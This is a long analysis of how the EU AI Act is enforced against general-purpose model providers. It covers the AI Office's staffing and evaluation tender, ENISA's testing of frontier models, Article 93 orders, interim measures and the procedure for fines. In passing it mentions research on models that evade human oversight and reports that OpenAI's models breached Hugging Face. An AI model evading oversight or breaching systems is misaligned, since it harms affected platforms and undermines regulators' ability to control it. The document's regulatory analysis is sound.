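The Office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn packages worth more than a million dollars, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more. The UK government has allowed its testing body, the AI Security Institute, to pay more than the usual civil service rates.

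The posts for 2027 start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, and the provider can then challenge it in court, so the staff who ran a test may have left before a judge asks how they did it.

Only EU citizens can apply for jobs at the AI Office, which rules out most researchers in the United States, Britain and China. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many European researchers have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission is also under pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any rule requires this and attributes it to an unstated political wish.

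Applicants also have to wait for a vacancy. They fill in the Office's form and register separately in the database of EPSO, the EU's staff selection office. When a post becomes vacant, the best matches may have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and the Commission does not have to offer a job to those who pass the test. Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting.

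The Office has still attracted some strong people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the UK institute. But at least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

### The €9 million tender

The Commission has bought some of the expertise it struggles to hire. In 2025 it invited bids for six lots of technical assistance on AI safety, worth €9.08 million in total, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids closed on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

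Five lots each cover one kind of systemic risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the value of three: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, €2 million for offensive cyber capabilities and €1.8 million for loss of control. That leaves about €3.5 million for harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks such as damage to democratic processes, and a sixth lot, for software to test AI agents.

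The contractors first hold workshops with the Office on how a model could cause harm. Each series of workshops should produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds to guide the tests, according to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a German listing of the tender. For biological weapons, for example, a workshop might list the steps an attacker would have to complete, pick the ones where a chatbot could help, and decide how much help would be serious. The contractors then build a test for those steps. They also help the Office adopt existing tests.

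The Commission will keep the new tests private. This is an advantage because questions in public tests tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Developers also can't tune a model to pass a test they have never seen.

The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will provide the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that will develop the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's work for the Commission on models that evade human oversight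 appears to be the loss-of-control lot.

Buying expertise this way avoids the citizenship rule, since the Commission can pay an American organisation whose researchers it could not employ. But the sums are small. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, which is a guess, €1.8 million pays for twelve years of one person's work, and the whole tender pays for about sixty. The Office also needs its own staff who understand the tests well enough to direct the contractors and defend the results in court.

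### The scientific adviser, the research centre and computers

The Office took a long time to find a lead scientific adviser to guide its work on testing. Applications closed in December 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the post was still vacant despite dozens of applications. In early August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. His field is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. By then the Code of Practice, the guidelines and the procedural regulation were finished. His brief also includes innovation and AI adoption, so he will not spend all his time on testing.

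The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) also helps the AI Office. Its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) sits on the AI Board alongside the member states. The JRC's published work on general-purpose models is mostly about methods, such as how to measure a model's capabilities and how well safety benchmarks capture systemic risks. This work is useful preparation, but it is no substitute for a team that can test a new model at short notice. ECAT also supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act, so the AI Office cannot count on all of its time.

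The Commission has not said publicly how much computing power the Office has for testing. The Office needs little of its own to test a closed model that runs on the provider's servers, but open models can require much more. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the Office would need at least two such servers to run one copy, and several times as much memory to fine-tune the whole model. The EU co-owns supercomputers that could do this, but researchers and companies already compete for time on them.

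### ENISA and the Mythos model

For cyber risks, the Commission can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA's first access to a frontier model came slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Most of the first organisations to get access were American, though the UK AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. No EU body was in that first group.

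Until August, the Commission had no power to require access to models. In May, OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Office's powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

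At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which lets key organisations try Mythos before a wider release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about secure access on the European side, and heise cites a Financial Times report that the talks also covered how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see.

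The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got the model, by then Mythos 5, in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

ENISA gained access by agreement with the companies. The Next Web calls this one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create. The power to test models is in Article 92, not Article 55 as The Next Web says, which sets out providers' duties. The prospect of compulsory access may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the Commission has not said whether it did. An Article 92 decision might not have been quicker, because Mythos has never been generally available and Anthropic might have disputed whether it was on the EU market.

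It is also uncertain how much the AI Office will learn from ENISA's tests. Project Glasswing exists mainly to help defenders find and fix flaws in important software, rather than to check whether Anthropic properly assesses and reduces its model's risks. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model ENISA received, and a version with stricter safeguards could give quite different results.

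### Comparison with the UK institute and the developers

The UK AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. A year later, the AI Office's two model units had fewer staff combined than the institute's 2025 technical team. The institute also started with more money, £100 million compared with €46.5 million for the Office.

The comparison slightly favours the UK because its institute enforces no law, so its staff can spend their time on research and testing, while the Office's staff also answer complaints and build legal cases. The institute can also hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says its founders deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It got to test Mythos months before ENISA, despite having no legal power to demand access. Technical skill and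 good relations with developers evidently matter a lot, although only the Office can compel a provider that refuses.

The Office can use some of this work. The EU and the UK both belong to an international network of government testing bodies, which Christoph notes is developing shared evaluation methods. The Office therefore doesn't have to develop every method itself, but it still needs staff in Brussels to run the tests.

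Developers do not routinely publish how many people test their models, so there is no good figure to compare with the Office's headcount. Headcounts would also miss much of the difference in capacity. A developer's testers can use every version of the model, including unfinished ones, on the company's own computers and for as long as they like. They can also ask the engineers who trained the model about anything odd they find. Forty officials with twenty days of access could not test a model as thoroughly as forty of the developer's own testers.

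### How many people the job needs

The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph. It considers the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Christoph does not reproduce the calculation behind the number. In December 2024, Voss asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer.

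Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since adopted the target of 160 staff in an open letter to the Commission, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. The item compares this with the 36 staff then reported in the news, which would mean more than quadrupling the team. That overstates the gap, because 36 counts only the safety unit, and supervising models also takes lawyers. The target is a little more than double the combined staff of both units.

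The Commission's budget proposal would add 38 people, bringing the two units to 110, which is 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommends for 2030. But if only 35 people work on enforcement today, the new posts would bring that total to 73, less than half the recommended number. The size of the shortfall depends largely on how many of the staff are needed for work on AI systems.

### Who pays for supervision

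Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the cost and divides it among them, mainly by their number of EU users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The first round of fees, in 2023, came to about €45 million, roughly as much as the AI Office's start-up funding.

The AI Act has no such fee for model providers. The Office depends on the EU budget, so its posts compete for money with everything else the EU funds. Recruitment under the vacancy notice also depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, which had not been agreed when the notice came out. Fines go into the general budget rather than to the Office. The Commission can recover some costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has spent the money.

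A fee would give the Office steadier funding, and model providers could certainly afford about €20 million a year between them. It would need new, carefully drafted legislation. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the DSA fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, although the Court gave it up to a year to correct this. Copying the DSA's cap, which is based on net income (profit), would also be a mistake, because an AI developer making a loss would pay nothing, however much supervision its models needed.

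Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI may already have to pay the DSA's fee. But that fee funds supervision under the DSA, not testing of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

### What the Office can manage

The Office has enough staff to review documents. It sent formal requests to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. Checking whether a provider has published a training summary or whether a safety report covers the required risks takes more patience than specialist skill, and lawyers can do much of it.

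Running standard tests should be manageable too, once the contractors deliver them. Most of the effort goes into designing a test. After that, a few people can run it on successive models through an API and compare the results with what the providers reported. The main risk is that tests go out of date, because models improve quickly and the €9 million will pay for only a limited number of new versions.

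A full evaluation is much harder. Suppose six specialists need three months to plan the tests, arrange access, run them and write up the results in a form that would hold up in court. If 24 people in the safety unit can do this work and spend half their time on it, the unit can run two evaluations at once and eight a year. These numbers are illustrative, and contractors could increase the number of evaluations. But tens of models may soon be above the threshold for systemic risk, and at eight a year the unit would need several years to evaluate each of them once.

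Emergencies would make this worse. An incident at one developer could suddenly take up half of that capacity, and a simultaneous incident at another could take up the rest. The lawyers would be under pressure at the same time, because each case that might end in a fine brings deadlines, requests to see the file and disputes over confidential documents.

Touzet advises the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The Office has so few staff that it has little choice, but it will then know much less about other providers, including smaller developers of open models.

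## Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

If a request for documents or an evaluation reveals a problem, the Commission can order the provider to deal with it. The current text of *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", and *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request. The Commission can order a measure without first opening proceedings for a fine.

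Each kind of measure has its own condition, as do two related tools, binding commitments and interim measures.

| Tool | Legal basis | Stated condition | Evaluation needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance measures | Article 93(1)(a) | Needed to comply with Article 53 or 54 | No |
| Mitigation measures | Article 93(1)(b) | Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | None beyond "necessary and appropriate" | No |
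| Binding commitments | Article 93(3) | An offer from the provider of a model with systemic risk | No |
| Interim measures | Article 5(3), procedural regulation | Urgency, risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | No |

### Compliance with Articles 53 and 54

The Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 without the Commission having to test the provider's model. For example, it could require a provider to publish a missing training summary or appoint a representative in the EU, and could easily check whether the provider had done so.

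Article 93(1)(a) does not list Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use this power to make a developer carry out adversarial testing or protect its model's weights properly. It can still fine a developer that fails to do so, because Article 101 covers infringements of "the relevant provisions" of the Act. It can also use Article 91 to ask about an incident the developer failed to report. But to change how the developer tests or protects its model, the Commission would normally need the power to order mitigation, which requires an evaluation.

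Oddly, the Commission can immediately order a small developer to finish its paperwork, but must evaluate a frontier model before ordering its developer to make it safer. The legislators may have intended this, because Article 55 is so general that an order to comply with it would be open to dispute, whereas an order based on tests can identify a specific fault. Or the omission may be an oversight, since recital 164, reproduced with *Article 94*, refers to measures to enforce "the obligations" and makes no exception for Article 55. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to add Article 55 to a list that clearly omits it.

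### Mitigation of a systemic risk

The Commission can order mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act does not define this phrase. A concern is less than proof, but "substantiated" implies evidence a court could examine, such as test results the Office can reproduce. The Commission can act before harm occurs, because the definition of systemic risk reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

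The concern must come from an Article 92 evaluation. A qualified alert from the scientific panel is not enough, however well supported, and neither is an incident report. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even so, the Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could order OpenAI to mitigate the risk. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would not count, because they are not Article 92 evaluations.

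This condition could seriously limit the Office's use of the power, since the Office can run only a few full evaluations a year. But no rule sets a minimum length for an evaluation. If researchers published an attack that defeats a model's safeguards, the Office could consult the AI Board, demand API access and repeat the attack in a few days. A narrow test like this could justify an order to fix that weakness, but not an order to overhaul the developer's safety work in general.

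### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 sets no specific condition for removing a model from the EU market, the most severe measure it provides. Read literally, it allows the Commission to do this without an evaluation or a breach of the Act, but a court would be unlikely to accept that reading. EU measures must be proportionate, so the Commission would have to show why a milder order would not work. Recital 164 also treats restriction and withdrawal as ways to enforce the Act's obligations, which suggests that the provider must have breached one.

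Those obligations include the ones in Article 55, so the Commission might be able to restrict a model over inadequate testing even though it could not order the provider to test it properly. It could then lift the restriction once the provider had done the tests. The provider would object that this bypassed the evaluation required before the Commission can order mitigation.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and notes that a restriction could be limited to certain versions or functions. The wording of an order would matter, because an order against "the model" could remove every version from the same pre-training run, including safe ones.

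The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, the two would be nearly the same. The provider would close EU accounts, block connections from EU IP addresses and have cloud companies that resell the model do the same. Some users would get around the block with a virtual private network, but most businesses would lose access.

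Products built on the model would stop working too, unless their makers could switch to another model. Cornelißen advises developers to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting. He cites the US government's block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly access can disappear.

Recalling a model hardly works once people have downloaded its weights. The provider can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but Article 93 allows orders only against providers, not against the sites or the people who have the files. Some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable, so the provider cannot withdraw permission to use the model. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. National authorities can act against companies that sell AI systems built on the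 model, which might remove it from commercial products but would not stop criminals from using copies they already have.

### Binding commitments

The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering mitigation measures during the structured dialogue. The Commission can make these measures binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, the developer of a model that helps users write malware might offer to limit its strongest version to customers whose identity it has verified. The Office could secure this change without completing an evaluation. It could not settle a dispute over a missing training summary this way, because Article 93(3) covers only commitments that address a systemic risk.

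Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding of infringement. In *Alrosa*, a 2010 case about the diamond trade, the Court of Justice accepted that such commitments may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered. If the same applies under the AI Act, a developer could commit to regular outside testing even though the Commission could not order it under Article 93(1)(a).

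Broken commitments are harder to punish under the AI Act than under competition law. In competition cases, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking a binding commitment, without proving the original infringement. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for failing to offer some Windows users the choice of browsers it had promised in 2009. Article 101 of the AI Act has no separate penalty for broken commitments. It penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a court might well decide that a commitment offered by the provider is not a requested measure.

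The European Commission's procedural regulation lets it reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly. It would then have to prove an infringement, as in any other case. The March 2026 draft of the regulation allowed it to reopen proceedings "at any time", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe objected that this would leave providers permanently uncertain, and wanted reopening to require significant new evidence. The final text omits "at any time", but the Commission can still reopen proceedings on grounds the text doesn't list. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a safeguard that works when the Commission closes a case may fail against an attack invented later.

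Competition law also requires the Commission to publish a summary of proposed commitments and invite comments before accepting them, but Article 93 does not. Christoph thinks commitments could become a powerful tool if the Office uses them early and openly, but that accepting vague assurances would lead providers to conclude the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

### The provider's rights

Under Article 94, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it orders a measure. It can act first if health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must notify the provider of any measure without delay and explain how to challenge it.

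The provider has two months to challenge the order in the General Court. As with a decision on access, it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the order. The final judgment could take years, so for a provider that could lose its European revenue within days, an application for suspension would probably matter more.

Ten working days is a short time for a provider to argue against the withdrawal of its model. A provider facing a possible fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and can then ask to see the file. The procedural regulation gives no access to the file before that stage, so a provider facing an earlier withdrawal order would have to rely on the general right to see one's file under the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

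### Interim measures

Recalling a model does little once people have downloaded it, so the Commission may need to act before the provider releases the weights. Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. Article 5(3) sets no time limit on the measures.

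Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that it already offers in the EU as a chatbot. The Commission could order the developer to delay publication if it had evidence that the model gives usable help with making a pathogen and that the developer had not assessed this risk. A similar order would be harder to justify for an entirely new model. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If so, a developer still testing a new model would have no duty under the Act, and the Commission could not show even an apparent breach.

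The AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. CCIA Europe argues that the Commission therefore cannot create a power to impose them in an implementing regulation, and that existing legislation provides this power only for AI systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*, implementing acts cannot change the main law. The Court of Justice held in a 2014 case on EURES, the EU's job-search network, that they cannot supplement it either.

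The legal basis for the procedural regulation also fits Article 5(3) poorly. Article 101(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Article 5(3) of the regulation applies only before those proceedings open. The legislators also expressly included interim measures in the Digital Services Act, so they may have deliberately left such measures out of the AI Act's rules for models.

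The best precedent for the Commission is the Court of Justice's *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). A camera dealer in Belfast complained that Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked the Commission to have them restored during the investigation. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis to do this, since the competition regulation at the time did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the Commission's power to order an end to infringements included the interim measures needed to keep that power from becoming "ineffectual or even illusory".

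The same reasoning applies well to open-weight models. The power to order a model's withdrawal is of little use if the provider can publish the weights before the Commission finishes its investigation. On this view, the interim power comes from Article 93 of the Act, and the procedural regulation only limits how the Commission may use it. But the competition regulation in *Camera Care* dated from 1962. The EU has repeatedly written interim powers into its laws since then, so a court may conclude that their absence from the 2024 Act was deliberate.

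An urgent order would be easier to defend if the Commission based it directly on Article 93(1)(c) and used Article 5(3) only for the procedure. *Camera Care* also requires interim measures to be temporary, limited to what the situation requires and open to challenge in court, so a fixed end date would strengthen the order.

CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard and does not require a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did not add either safeguard to the final text. Article 94 should still guarantee a hearing, because the Act takes precedence over an implementing regulation. In urgent cases, however, the hearing could come after the order.

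Uuk supported interim measures because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it. He asked the Commission to confirm that the measures could apply to models already on the market and to allow them after proceedings had opened. The Commission made neither change. Article 5(3) probably covers models already on the market because of the word "including", but it explicitly limits interim measures to the period before proceedings open. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it can no longer order interim measures under Article 5(3) in those cases, although it can still use Article 93.

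The Commission may rarely use interim measures even if the courts uphold its power to order them. In competition law, where the power is explicit, it had ordered none since 2001, according to *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* (2019) by Vesterdorf, a former president of the General Court. It ordered one against the chipmaker Broadcom in the month the paper was written. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no interim measure or Article 93 order against a model provider.

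## Fines and the procedure that leads to them

Article 101 of the AI Act sets out what the Commission can fine a model provider for and how large the fines can be. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, considers the reply, and then either adopts a decision or closes the case. By early December 2026, it had not opened any proceedings. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the first could open that month or in January.

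### What the Commission can fine

The official text of Article 101, published by the European Commission, allows a fine if a provider has "intentionally or negligently" done any of the following:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act, for example by not publishing a training summary
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
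- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission can therefore fine a provider for refusing access even if the provider's model is safe and its paperwork complete. In 2017 the Commission used a similar power under merger law to fine Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about whether it could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. The fine did not depend on the merger having harmed anyone.

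To impose a fine, the Commission has to establish intent or negligence, and a court can annul the fine if it does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million data protection fine on Amazon in March 2026 because the national authority had not assessed whether Amazon was at fault. The authority had also not considered the full range of corrective measures. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but sent the case back to the authority.

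Negligence is not very hard to prove. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the 2023 judgment behind the Amazon ruling, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. The authority does not have to show that senior managers knew about it. If the Court reads Article 101 the same way, the Commission could fine a developer for a missing risk assessment without proving that anyone decided to skip it.

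Negligence would be harder to show where the duty is vague. Article 55 requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and a provider could argue that nobody knew in 2026 what that meant for a new kind of agent. Legal advice alone would not excuse the provider, since the Court rejected that defence in *Schenker*, a 2013 cartel case. But uncertainty about the law can reduce the fine. In 2001 the Commission fined Deutsche Post only a symbolic €1,000 for abusing its market power, partly because the law had been unclear.

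### One ceiling for all four grounds

The maximum fine on each of the four grounds is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for obstruction, though some commentary says there is one. Christoph, writing for Lawfare, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that ignore information requests or deny access for evaluations. Those figures match a tier in Article 99, which covers other fines under the Act, mostly for AI systems, and is probably the source of the confusion. The tier appears in the text of Article 99 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, correctly attributes it to that article. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling would be €100 million at 1%, compared with €300 million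 under Article 101.

Article 99 gives small companies the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no equivalent rule. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces a ceiling of €15 million, more than seven years' revenue. A university that releases a model and has no turnover in the ordinary sense faces the same ceiling. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission could not lawfully impose close to that amount for a minor breach, but the ceiling itself does not protect small providers.

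The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Largest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €356.5 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | €10.7 billion | €10.7 billion | 3% |

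The last row uses the annual accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is $12.1 billion. The conversion uses the average rate of $1.13 to the euro in the Bank of Finland's *Average annual exchange rates for the year 2025*.

This calculation assumes that the whole group's turnover counts. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law normally includes a parent company that controls the offender. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". For Google the difference would be small, since it earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. It would matter much more for a large group that develops its models in a subsidiary with few sales. The Commission would argue that the subsidiary and its parent are one economic unit, and that a fine based only on the subsidiary's turnover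 would not be "dissuasive", as Article 101 requires. The subsidiary could reply that the legislators used "undertaking" in Article 99 but not in Article 101.

For a fast-growing developer, the year used to measure turnover can matter more than the percentage. In competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At 3%, the first half of 2025 would add $36 million to the ceiling for a fine adopted in 2026, while the first half of 2026 would add $489 million to the ceiling for a fine adopted in 2027. A long investigation can therefore raise the maximum fine for an old breach. Anthropic's operating losses in both periods do not lower the ceiling, because turnover is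 revenue before costs.

Article 101 is unclear about whether its 3% ceiling applies to each infringement separately. The Commission's fine on Facebook combined two fines of €55 million, one for each misleading answer. If the Commission could do the same under Article 101, a provider that breached Article 55 and then lied about it might face fines of up to 6% of its turnover. The wording slightly favours the provider, because "fines not exceeding 3%" reads like a limit on the total.

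### How the Commission sets the amount

When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account any commitments it has made binding under Article 93(3) and any the provider has made under a code of practice.

Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation contains a formula for calculating fines. For cartels, the Commission's 2006 guidelines take up to 30% of a company's sales of the product concerned and multiply that by the number of years the infringement lasted. This method would work badly for a model that the provider gives away, or for a search engine that earns money from advertising and uses a model to summarise results. Providers can calculate the maximum fine, but they can only guess at the likely amount until the Commission publishes a method or decides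 several cases.

### From opening to reply

The European Commission's procedural regulation allows the Commission to open proceedings over any conduct listed in Article 101. The regulation does not specify how strong the Commission's suspicion must be to open proceedings, and it sets no deadline for the next step.

If the Commission still intends to impose a fine after investigating, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, which are in effect the charges. Under the rights of the defence, the Commission can base its decision only on objections that the provider has had a chance to answer. If it discovers a further breach after sending the findings, it must either send new findings or leave that breach out of its decision.

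The Commission then sets a deadline of at least 21 days for the provider to reply, and can extend it on a reasoned request. It can disregard anything that arrives late. The minimum was 14 days in the March 2026 draft, as PPC Land reported, and is four weeks in competition law.

The reply must be in an official EU language and no longer than 50 pages. At the maximum of 4,700 characters per page, that allows nearly 40,000 words. Annexes that contain only evidence, such as test results, do not count toward the limit, but legal argument does. The three-week deadline is more of a burden than the page limit, because it leaves a developer little time to repeat an evaluation whose result it disputes, particularly if the Office took months to run it.

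The regulation provides only for written observations. In competition cases, a company can also ask for an oral hearing, where it can answer the case in front of officials and national authorities. A provider under the AI Act could ask the Office for a meeting, but has no right to one under these rules. This is a disadvantage in a dispute over tests, because an hour's conversation with engineers could often resolve a misunderstanding about how a model works.

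### Access to the file

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The regulation distinguishes between what the provider can read and what its outside advisers can read.

The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions. The provider must give the Commission these advisers' names in advance. The advisers may not be employees of the provider or tell it what they have read. An adviser who joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years after it ends, must inform the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the confidential documents.

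Suppose the Office compares a provider's safeguards with those of three competitors and states in its findings that the provider's are well below the industry norm. The provider's outside experts could read the competitors' answers and check whether the comparison is fair. They could not ask the provider's own engineers whether a competitor's method would work on their model, since that would reveal the method. This arrangement protects trade secrets well, but the engineers, who know the model best, cannot read the evidence.

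Within a week of gaining access, the advisers can ask the Commission to prepare a redacted version of a particular document for their client or to admit more advisers. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, if the access is indispensable to the defence. The regulation does not pause the provider's deadline to reply during this process. Most providers would need to ask for an extension, and the Commission would be wise to grant it, because a court can annul a fine if the company could not defend itself properly.

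The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. A provider might therefore never see the panel's deliberations on an alert that led to the case against it. The Commission can still disclose and use such documents if it needs them to prove an infringement.

If access through outside advisers would cause disproportionate delay or work, the Commission can instead give the provider a redacted file. Either way, the provider may use the documents only in these proceedings and in related cases under the AI Act. It could not, for example, use a competitor's document in a patent dispute in California.

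### Business secrets

Anyone who supplies a document may have to mark the secrets in it, justify each claim of secrecy, and provide a version for others to read that replaces each secret passage with a short description. If they miss the deadline, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. This rule discourages companies from marking everything as confidential.

If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, it must announce that it intends to disclose the information and allow a week for objections. If the supplier objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. This gives the supplier a very short time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision before disclosure, which a court cannot undo once a competitor has read the information.

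The regulation treats people who volunteer documents as having agreed to disclosure under the rules on access to the file, so a former employee's report could reach the provider's outside lawyers. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. A report that identifies a whistleblower seems a clear candidate for this exception. However, the Commission could not easily base a fine on a document that it refuses to show the defence, so it would do better to use the report as a lead and then request the underlying records from the provider.

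### Decision, closure and payment

If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that provider has a right to comment before the Commission closes the proceedings. The Commission can reopen them later.

The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision. Article 101 does not require it to publish a fine, though it must inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The procedural regulation lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision contain secrets, which suggests that it intends to publish redacted versions. Publication would help other providers learn what the vaguer duties require.

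If a provider does not pay a fine voluntarily, the EU treaties allow the Commission to enforce it through the national courts of the member states, which can order the seizure of bank accounts or other assets. This works well against a company with offices and customers in Europe, but may not work at all against a developer in Asia or America that publishes its models for free and owns nothing in the EU, because foreign courts do not generally collect penalties for other governments.

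### Review by the EU courts

As with an order, the provider has two months to challenge a fine in the General Court. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge does not suspend the duty to pay, but in competition cases the Commission accepts a bank guarantee until the courts have ruled.

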